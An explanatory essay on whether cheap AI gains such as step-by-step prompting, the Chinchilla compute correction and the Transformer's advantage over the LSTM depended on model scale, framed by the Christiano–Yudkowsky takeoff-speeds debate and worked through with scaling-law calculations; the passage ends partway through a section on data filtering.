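# Do cheap AI ideas depend on expensive models? Scale, timing and the question of missed gains

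## Cheap ideas, expensive models and the puzzle of late discovery

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and a good one costs a great deal to build. Models improve partly because developers spend more on computing power and data, and partly because researchers find better ways to use what they have. Some of these methods cost very little. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers takes one extra sentence in the request. Training a model on its own attempts at mathematics problems, and rewarding it when an automatic check finds the answer correct, takes a fairly simple loop and, at first, a small fraction of the computing power used to build the model.

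Both ideas produced large gains but came late. OpenAI released GPT-3, by far the largest language model of its day, in 2020. Step-by-step prompting came into general use in 2022, and the first commercial models trained to reason at length appeared in 2024. Companies were investing heavily in language models throughout those years. If adding one sentence to a prompt could improve results so much, why did so few people look for it?

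The field may have overlooked something valuable that was easy to find. Or there may have been nothing to overlook, because the sentence has no effect until models are good enough to benefit from it. The answer affects what to expect next, since AI forecasters disagree about how quickly a well-funded field uses up its easy improvements.

### How developers build and measure a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Prompting is not part of either stage because it changes the model's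 input, not the model itself.

Researchers measure the computing power used for training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If it gave that token a probability of one, the loss is zero. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

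A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. A common form is L = E + kC^(−α), where C is compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute one used, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the loss above E. Adding compute is a dependable but expensive way to make progress, so an idea that halves the compute needed for the same result is worth as much as a doubled budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, likewise describes progress in AI software as better algorithms or data reducing the training compute that a given level of capability requires.

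### The efficient-market expectation

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can expect to find easy profits. The same reasoning applies to research. Where many well-funded groups compete and the rewards are obvious, somebody should take each easy gain soon after it becomes available. The remaining gains are small or hard to get, and the sum of many small gains looks like a smooth curve.

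That reasoning also depends on new gains arriving a few at a time or each being modest. If a dozen large gains became available on the same day and rival companies took all of them within a month, the market would have worked perfectly, but the graph would still jump.

In AI, the expectation grew out of a debate about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human ability, would arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether it would come as a sudden breakthrough in a small group or as a continuous acceleration across the economy, and thought the second more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. The essay also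 makes the argument in terms of money. If a project can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much for a system that could transform it. This assumes that investors see such opportunities and act on them.

The supposition became explicit in September 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano argued about the essay in a long written conversation. Yudkowsky expects progress to jump. Christiano said that his own view predicts easier improvement where people have spent little money than where they have spent a lot. Yudkowsky then offered the case of an AI system that starts working only once somebody tells its builders about a trick such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady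 range. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects. But, in line with the efficient-market expectation, he denied that it happens at the state of the art ("sota"), "because the projects at sota have picked the low hanging fruit".

Yudkowsky called the resulting picture "perfectly anti-Thielian", after the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovators need to believe in secrets, meaning discoverable things that few people yet know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's hypothesis implies that nobody will spend a billion dollars on the key path to AGI before somebody else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thought that many advances in the history of technology had instead come from areas with little funding inside large fields. His example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go.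 Companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no other team of similar size and backing was trying to build a system just like it.

Christiano read the same case the other way. When he and Yudkowsky took up the subject again a few days later, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he pointed out that Go programs had gained about one "stone" of playing strength a year from 1980 to 2015. He eventually conceded that DeepMind's later system AlphaZero was probably about ten years ahead of that trend. But hardly anybody had been investing in better Go programs, and his view allows for leaps in neglected areas. Yudkowsky challenged the premise, replying that even financial markets react late, though they have far more participants than AI research and far lower barriers to entry. Markets were falling that week over the Chinese property firm Evergrande, whose troubles he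 had read about several weeks before.

Cotra described Christiano as "more EMH-y" than Yudkowsky (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis), which does not mean he believes markets are perfect. Christiano said he shared some of Yudkowsky's sense that the world is inefficient, though much less of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate for general readers, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His expectation is therefore a matter of degree, so one late idea cannot refute it, though several would count against it.

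### Why late cheap ideas look like counterexamples

How awkward depends on the size of the gain, and Christiano gave a rough number. The things he would count as evidence for Yudkowsky's side included changes to algorithms or architecture that improve loss as much as a tenfold increase in model size would, on tasks that look economically valuable. He added that he might expect one such innovation in any given important task, so the number of innovations matters more than whether one occurs at all.

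In November 2021 Yudkowsky offered a candidate, EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million. DeepMind had worked hard on the problem, so neglect could not explain why it had missed the improvement. However, the 2,000-fold difference in frames is not a measured gain. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not easily find out how many frames MuZero would have needed to reach the same score.

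Step-by-step prompting seems harder to reconcile with the efficient-market view than EfficientZero, because it required no new system. Anyone with access to a suitable model could have typed the prompt. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took more engineering, but its main ingredients were old. Both ideas concerned language models, which were by then one of the least neglected areas of AI.

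A defender of the expectation has some replies that don't depend on scale. Christiano's test, read strictly, concerns loss, and a prompt doesn't change the model's loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on where the efficiency of language models has come from, associates Christiano with the view that people in machine learning get close to the ceiling of efficiency very quickly. It leaves aside paradigm shifts, in which they start trying to do something different, and puts long reasoning among the changes that nobody can properly express as "efficiency". So perhaps the expectation never covered these ideas. But if every large surprise counts as doing something different, the expectation no longer has much bearing on surprises.

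The argument also depends on what counts as the market. Language models drew heavy investment, but most of it went into making them larger, and the study of prompts may have been the kind of thinly funded area Yudkowsky had in mind. The conversation of September 2021 offers a little evidence of where informed people were looking. Yudkowsky thought only a big architectural innovation would fix GPT-3's poor grasp of what was going on. Christiano expected more layers to be enough, perhaps with a change to the loss that training minimizes. They discussed five possible innovations, including a longer memory, layers that solve optimization problems, and random internal actions trained by reinforcement. The last is at least related to what came later. A better prompt was not among the five, but Yudkowsky had asked for architectural innovations, so the omission is weak evidence that neither man had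 thought of it.

### Four ways an idea can depend on scale

The most important reply here is that the ideas, though cheap and valuable, could not have worked earlier, or not well enough for anyone to care. Christiano made a version of this argument in 2021, when he explained to Cotra how he expected research to go. He said that people take the easiest improvements first, including "new fruit that becomes more important as you scale". As a small example, he said that adding layers to a model eventually fails unless somebody fixes the normalization, a problem that appears only in large models.

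"It depends on scale" can mean several things, and they do not excuse a late discovery equally well.

An idea may work only above some threshold of ability. Advice to check a sum by working it a second way helps a pupil who can add, but it doesn't help one who can't, and may lead that pupil to abandon a lucky guess that was right. In AI, the leading candidate for such an idea is step-by-step prompting. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is probably another, since a model that never reaches a right answer never gets a reward to learn from. If the threshold is real, even the most alert researchers would have tried the idea on earlier models, seen it fail and moved on.

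Other ideas yield larger gains as compute grows. Alphabetical filing is hardly faster than rummaging when an office has twenty documents, but with a hundred thousand the same method is many hundreds of times faster. The standard AI example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer matched an LSTM with 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such growth explains why people might dismiss an idea when they first meet it, but not why nobody has the idea in the first place.

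Some methods are cheap to run but need the outputs of a large model. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on what a larger one has written, is the obvious example. This dependence explains why such a method wasn't used before the larger model existed, though not necessarily any delay after that.

Finally, an idea may work at every size, but the evidence that it works may appear only in large tests. Suppose a new road layout prevents one crash in every hundred thousand journeys. It does so from the first day, but a village that tried it for a month couldn't tell, and only a nationwide study could show the benefit.

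Real cases mix these forms. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected a mistake in how the field divided compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it read. The correction is known as Chinchilla, after their model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses at two reasons why it took so long. The mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required many massive training runs. In the first, the gain grows with compute, and in the second, only large tests reveal the idea's value. The essay was written quickly by someone who disclaims expertise, so this is a hypothesis about one case, but it shows how an idea that costs almost nothing to adopt can be very expensive to discover.

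### The cost of an idea and the cost of what it stands on

Whether an idea is cheap depends on which costs are counted. In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he is surprised when research produces a result worth far more than was spent on it, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked. By that standard, step-by-step prompting should surprise him if the only cost is typing the sentence, since the return is then absurdly high. The return may be quite ordinary if the cost of the model is included.

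Whether to count the cost of the model depends on the question. It should be included when judging whether the whole research program paid off. But once a company has trained the model, that money is already spent, and trying another prompt adds only the cost of the prompt itself. From then on, the efficient-market expectation applies fully.

The effort of searching also has to be counted. Yudkowsky remarked to Christiano and colleagues that it is not very hard to find a big change to try, and much harder to find one that works. Looking back, people see the sentence that succeeded and assume it took no effort to find. They don't see the many other sentences, training tricks and architectures that failed or that nobody had time to try. A delay in discovery is also less surprising if only three companies have a model above the threshold and they let few outsiders use it, because very few people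 can then look for ideas about that model.

Scale can explain an idea's late discovery only up to the date of the first model on which the idea would have worked. If someone used the idea within a few weeks of that date, the field was about as quick as the efficient-market expectation requires. A two-year delay would need an explanation other than the model's price.

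## How to measure a gain that grows with compute

When an idea helps at every model size but helps more as compute grows, there is no size at which it starts to work. The relevant measure is therefore how much it helped at the compute budgets people had at the time.

Researchers express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. Most estimates treat the gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that a model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C FLOP.

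The function depends on the measure of performance, so the gain measured by loss may differ from the gain measured on a benchmark. The function is also undefined if the new method reaches a loss below the level where the old one flattens out, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

### Parallel and diverging curves

Scaling laws make it possible to calculate f. Suppose the old method follows L = E + aC^(−α) and the new one follows L = E + bC^(−β), where both have the same floor E. Spend C on the old method and C′ on the new. The losses match when

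bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α), which gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).

The gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant. The two methods are then parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the new one needs the same fraction of the old one's compute at every scale, so a single small-scale test would be enough to measure the gain. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows as a power of compute. Lines with different slopes must cross, and with less compute than at the crossing point, the new method is worse than the old one.

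### The LSTM and the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues applied this to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, whereas a Transformer accesses all the earlier tokens directly.

They trained both designs on C4, a large collection of web text. The Transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before it reached its most efficient point.

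Such a comparison depends heavily on the training settings. For each design, the team tried eight learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model, at each of eleven widths. Each trial used only 5 per cent of the recommended number of tokens. The team then fitted a line relating the best learning rate to model size. For the LSTM, they mostly followed a strong recipe from 2017, but dropped its protection against overfitting after a check in which removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

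They then took the best loss reached at each budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to each design:

- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

In the formula for f, the exponent of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. The constant is (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093), or about 1/4,175. So f(C) is roughly C^0.28 / 4,175, and each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain.

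| Compute spent on the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a Transformer needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365 |

The same formula gives a gain of 1 at about 10¹³ FLOP, the crossing point. That is a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so the LSTM's supposed advantage below it doesn't matter in practice.

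Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 where both designs reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 where both reach 4.4. The formula gives about 7 and 25 at those points, and rounding in the published exponents is enough to explain the difference. The researchers also report a gain of 77 at the compute levels of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. At a loss of 5.3, the gain was 5.9 when they compared individual training runs instead of the fitted lines. The slightly different gains that Epoch AI described come from the first version of the paper.

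"The gain at 10²² FLOP" can mean either how much less compute a Transformer would need to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, or how much more an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with that amount. The two figures are equal only if the lines are parallel. When the lines diverge, the second is larger, because an LSTM has to move much further along its own flatter line to match a large Transformer. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023, the first figure is 365-fold and the second is about 3,600-fold. The paper's formal definition corresponds to the first, but its totals for 2023 agree with the published fits only if C is the Transformer's compute, as in the second.

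Earlier work summarized the switch in one multiplier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the historical record of published models and gives a median estimate of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a gain of 60. If the gain grows with compute, a single multiplier is a kind of average over whatever model sizes are in the data.

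An older experiment by a different team, on speech instead of text, also found that the gain grows with compute, but more slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon to predict the next stretch of recorded sound from 23,000 hours of voice commands. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformers improved faster, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167. Both designs had the same floor, as the formula for f assumes. With those exponents, the gain grows as C^0.15, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 1.4, compared with 1.9 in the experiment on text. The two tasks are too different for these numbers to match.

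### Progress relative to what?

A gain that grows with compute makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Suppose also that developers train larger Transformers in between but nobody improves the algorithm. Somebody who measures efficiency against the LSTM will find a further tenfold improvement over those seven years, or about 39 per cent a year, all of it from spending more on an idea from 2017.

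Gundlach and colleagues did this calculation for a realistic series of models, assuming that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has historically. Their models are Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic. Measured against the LSTM, the algorithmic efficiency of this series rises by about 63 per cent a year. It does not rise when measured against an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, because the mixture of experts has a constant twofold advantage over the dense model in the calculation.

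Both rates correctly describe the same models, because a rate of algorithmic progress is defined only relative to a chosen comparison method. Fast measured progress against an old method is therefore no evidence that researchers are still finding new methods. A forecaster who treats it as evidence will expect continued progress from research even if spending stops growing.

The figure of zero is less certain than the argument it illustrates. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model grows with compute. They predicted more than a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. A model they then trained to this design, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion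 parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. By their fitted formula, the design's advantage grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute budgets grew at their historical rate, this would be measured as a gain of roughly 15 per cent a year over dense Transformers.

Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much depends on scale. Theory leaves some room for the opposite view. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), mixtures of experts have the same scaling exponents as dense networks when only active parameters are counted, and adding experts can change mainly the constants. Either way, the measured rate still depends on the reference, since 15 per cent is very different from 63 per cent.

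The same problem affects estimates from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the compute needed for a given ability might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. There was too little data to check this, so the paper assumes that the rate does not depend on scale.

### How far the lines will stretch

The table above goes up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the experiments stopped far below that. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. The fit begins at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's line is fitted to roughly one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated over five more. Even the gain of 29 is somewhat beyond the measured range, because by the fitted line an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI described the comparable extrapolation in the paper's first version as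 "heroically extrapolating".

Small errors in slope become large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on their estimate of a 3,360-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. That total combines the switch to the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, mixture of experts and several smaller changes. On a logarithmic scale, most of it comes from changes whose benefit depends on scale. They made the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's 25 per cent wider or narrower and recalculated the total.

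The total depends on which point on the line stays fixed when the slope changes. Keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Keeping the power law's coefficient fixed instead gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million. This second method fixes the line at a budget of one FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data, so changing the slope makes the line miss the measured losses. The narrower range is therefore the fairer test, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end.

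The gap between the two exponents is 0.026, and it could be wrong by a quarter, or 0.0065, if different training settings or data would have produced another line. Scatter of the points around the line seems unlikely to cause an error that large, since it gives a 95 per cent interval of only ±0.001 on the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues expect training settings and data to be the main sources of error. For the Transformer alone, they cite exponents from other teams of 0.092 to 0.106 in one study and 0.154 in another, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Published exponents for a single design thus differ by more than the whole gap between the two designs. The choice of 1.9 as the floor matters much less than these differences.

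The paper's estimates have also changed between versions, which suggests how uncertain they are. Gundlach and colleagues put the total for 2012 to 2023 at 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about twice the current figure. The gain at 2017 compute levels fell from 91 in the first version to 77. Estimates closer to the data have changed less, as one would expect.

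The less certain numbers also matter less for the question of late ideas. Whether researchers should have noticed the Transformer's value in 2017 depends on its advantage at the compute budgets of 2017 and below, not at those of 2023. A sevenfold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is already large. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a graphics chip from 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but small experiments were enough to show it, which is not true of some other ideas.

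### Was the LSTM given a fair trial?

The most serious doubt is about the LSTM's slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but made no comparable effort for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling them. They accept that an extensive search for good settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They also point out that many researchers thought SGD, an older training algorithm, was inherently worse than Adam for Transformers until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

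The shape of their LSTM adds to the doubt. It had a single layer at every size, so the team enlarged it only by making it wider. A model must also store a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and that table grows with the width. In the largest LSTM, the table accounts for about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for processing the text, compared with about 16 million outside the table in the largest Transformer. The LSTM's line may therefore partly reflect the growth of a lookup table around a small network. However, the team also tried two layers, and those LSTMs had higher losses and a flatter slope.

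Later work has trained much larger relatives of the LSTM. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) explain in *ParaRNN* that nobody had done so before because each step of an LSTM's memory depends on the step before. A computer therefore has to work through a text in order, while a Transformer can process all of it in parallel during training. The team treated the whole chain of steps as one large system of equations and solved it by repeated approximation. Three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as going step by step.

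Danieli and colleagues then trained an adapted LSTM with about 7 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 9.16, against 9.55 for a Transformer of similar size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Training a model of this size on the recommended amount of data would take roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that budget, the fits of Gundlach and colleagues predict that an LSTM's loss will be about 0.57 higher than a Transformer's, which would make its perplexity about 76 per cent higher. The adapted LSTM's perplexity was instead 4 per cent lower. Results on tests of knowledge and common sense were more mixed, and the Transformer did better on some.

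*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the slopes of the Transformer and the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that can be trained in parallel. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, is a co-author. The paper analyses 672 training runs between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, a range that includes the budgets to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every budget. At the recommended ratio of data to parameters, its exponent was 0.047 and the Transformer's was 0.050, so neither design gains much on the other as compute grows. These exponents are not comparable with 0.067 and 0.093 because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a floor.

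These results refute the idea that any network with a running memory must fall further and further behind the Transformer. They do not show that better tuning in 2017 would have kept the LSTM competitive, because neither model is the LSTM of 2017. Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM's memory so that each component evolves separately, then used it in place of attention in a Transformer-style network that also includes parts of a newer design called Mamba. The xLSTM likewise alternates its memory layers with the kind of processing layers that Transformers use. Both teams could also draw on years of experience with Transformers.

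So the growing gain is probably real for the comparison that mattered historically, between the Transformer and the LSTM as people built it at the time. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Transformer's method of using information from earlier tokens and how much comes from the deep stack of layers around it. A FLOP count also leaves out the advantage of training in parallel. Even if a developer in 2017 had matched the Transformer's loss with an LSTM using the same number of operations, training would have taken much longer.

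## Which past training gains depended on scale

The Transformer was one of many changes that made pretraining more efficient after 2012. Researchers also improved the training algorithms, learned to divide compute better between model size and data, and made dozens of small adjustments to the network. If most of the progress came from changes that helped small models as much as large ones, scale can't explain when researchers found those changes.

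### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from a statistical fit to data on published models, so it gave the total gain without identifying the changes behind it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify those changes by experiment.

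In the first experiments, called ablations, researchers took a working Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one part at a time for an older version. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalizing the numbers before each block of processing instead of after it. Training with Adam instead of SGD gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the simple curve that each layer applies to its numbers) gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference.

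If these gains multiplied, four of the changes would together have cut compute 3.55-fold, but a Transformer with all four old parts needed only 1.33 times the compute of the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part does worse in a modern system than it did in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. The 1.33 comes from fitted lines, while individual training runs gave 2.7, so even the small-scale total is uncertain by a factor of two.

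That uncertainty is tiny compared with the 22,000-fold gain. Everything the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM, produced a combined gain of less than tenfold at this size. Improvements measured by other researchers accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

The switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits both grow with compute, account for most of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, they make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Together they contribute a gain of roughly 1,270-fold. Everything else contributes about 2.7-fold, the product of a twofold gain from mixture of experts and the factor of 1.33 above.

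In August 2026 Forethought was still quoting the first version of the paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. Forethought's essay compares this with a gain of only 155-fold from the same algorithms if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The reconstructed total is within a factor of seven of the original estimate, and better training data, which the team did not test, might explain the difference. But this agreement is weak evidence for the reconstruction, because the LSTM's line is a long extrapolation and the original estimate may also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the estimate of 22,000 could be ten times too high, because developers tend to use the best algorithms in their largest runs, and a statistical fit has trouble separating the effect of the algorithms from the effect of scale.

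The small-scale measurements are more reliable, and they matter more for the question of missed gains. If the changes that work at every size helped so little in total, the field lost little by finding any of them late, and a serious oversight would have to be among the few large changes.

### The price of the Kaplan rule

The Chinchilla correction is the clearest candidate because it required no invention. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this choice that strongly favoured size. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and training text should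 grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate what the mistake cost by taking DeepMind's fitted formula for loss as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor. The next term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the last is the loss that comes from too little text. If a developer chooses N and D as well as possible for each budget, the lowest compute that can reach a loss L is

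C_min = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

The Kaplan rule instead sets N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. Putting these into the loss formula gives the rule's loss at compute budget C. Dividing C by C_min for that loss gives the ratio of the compute the rule uses to the minimum needed.

| Compute budget (FLOP) | Overspending under the Kaplan rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | none |
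| 10²⁰ | 1.2-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.9-fold |
| 10²² | 3.4-fold |
| 10²³ | 7.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 18-fold |

The two rules agree almost exactly near 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range Kaplan's team tested, but diverge as compute increases. This gain therefore grows with compute for a different reason from the Transformer's. The model and training algorithm stay the same, but a slightly wrong exponent produces larger errors the further it is extrapolated. Later researchers traced the wrong exponent to the small size of the models, leaving the token table out of the parameter count, and using a fixed-length warm-up.

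GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives a size term of 0.06 and a text term of 0.25, for a total loss of about 2.00, so most of the loss above the floor came from too little text. The most compute-efficient way to reach the same loss would have been to train a model with about 15 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. That would have taken about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. The smaller model would also have needed about a twelfth of the compute to run, since the compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

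The exact split between parameters and tokens depends on the fitted constants, which imply more text than the usual recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter. The conclusion hardly changes under that recommendation, since a model that followed it would have matched GPT-3 with about two fifths of the compute. OpenAI had also improved on the Kaplan rule by using fewer parameters and more text. Following the rule with GPT-3's compute would have meant training about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes eleven times as much compute as necessary for the same performance.

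*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. The table supports the first claim well. At its budgets up to 10²⁰ FLOP, following the rule took at most 1.5 times as much compute as necessary, and near 10¹⁹ FLOP it wasted almost none.

The second half depends on what counts as soon. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with three times as much compute as it needed, and the correction came two years later. The essay also argues that finding the error took many massive runs, but the formula suggests that medium-sized ones could have been enough. At 10²¹ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a loss of 2.39 and the best split gives 2.33. Twelve runs of that size would have used about 4 per cent of GPT-3's compute, which is a lot for a university but not for a company about to train GPT-3.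 A difference of 0.06 is easy to confuse with the effect of a badly chosen learning rate, and nobody had an obvious reason to distrust a rule that fitted its own data. Still, scale explains why the error went unnoticed before 2020 much better than it explains why the correction took two more years.

### How much mixture of experts is worth

Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts differ in size and on whether it grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate of a constant twofold gain from earlier studies, because these models are hard to train well at the sizes their budget allowed. Most of those studies put the gain at twofold or a little less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for perhaps a threefold gain, after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024.

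Other measurements are much higher. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the advantage over dense models widens as both the model and the training budget grow. Forethought gives their estimate as 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues predicted a sevenfold gain for a budget a hundred times larger, but their formula gives only about 4.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Estimates for a single budget therefore range from twofold to 20-fold.

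People disagree partly because they are measuring different things, since "mixture of experts" covers many designs. Tian and colleagues held the arithmetic per token fixed and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256, so that the share in use at any moment fell as low as 0.8 per cent. The loss kept falling throughout that range. They also found that many small experts did better than a few large ones, up to a point. The best were about a sixth as wide as the model's main layers, whereas conventional designs had made experts four times as wide as those layers. Krajewski and colleagues likewise found that the conventional size was not the best choice at almost any compute budget.

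The early studies may therefore have correctly measured a poor version of the idea. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer recipes might depend on scale, but their study does not cover the years those recipes come from. Even so, the two higher estimates differ fourfold at the same budget, which is too much to rely on either number. There is better evidence that the gain grows than there is for its size, because both teams found growth in their own experiments.

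### Gains that shrink

Some methods help small models more than large ones, and data filtering seems to be one of them. The open web is full of spam, broken pages and repeated boilerplate, and developers normally discard most of it before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that a model with enough compute does better if developers keep everything.

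They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters to it, which kept between 2.1 per cent and about half of the text. Then they trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters repeatedly on the raw sample and on each filtered version. The smallest model never did as well when trained on the raw text as when trained on four of the five filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any filtered set.

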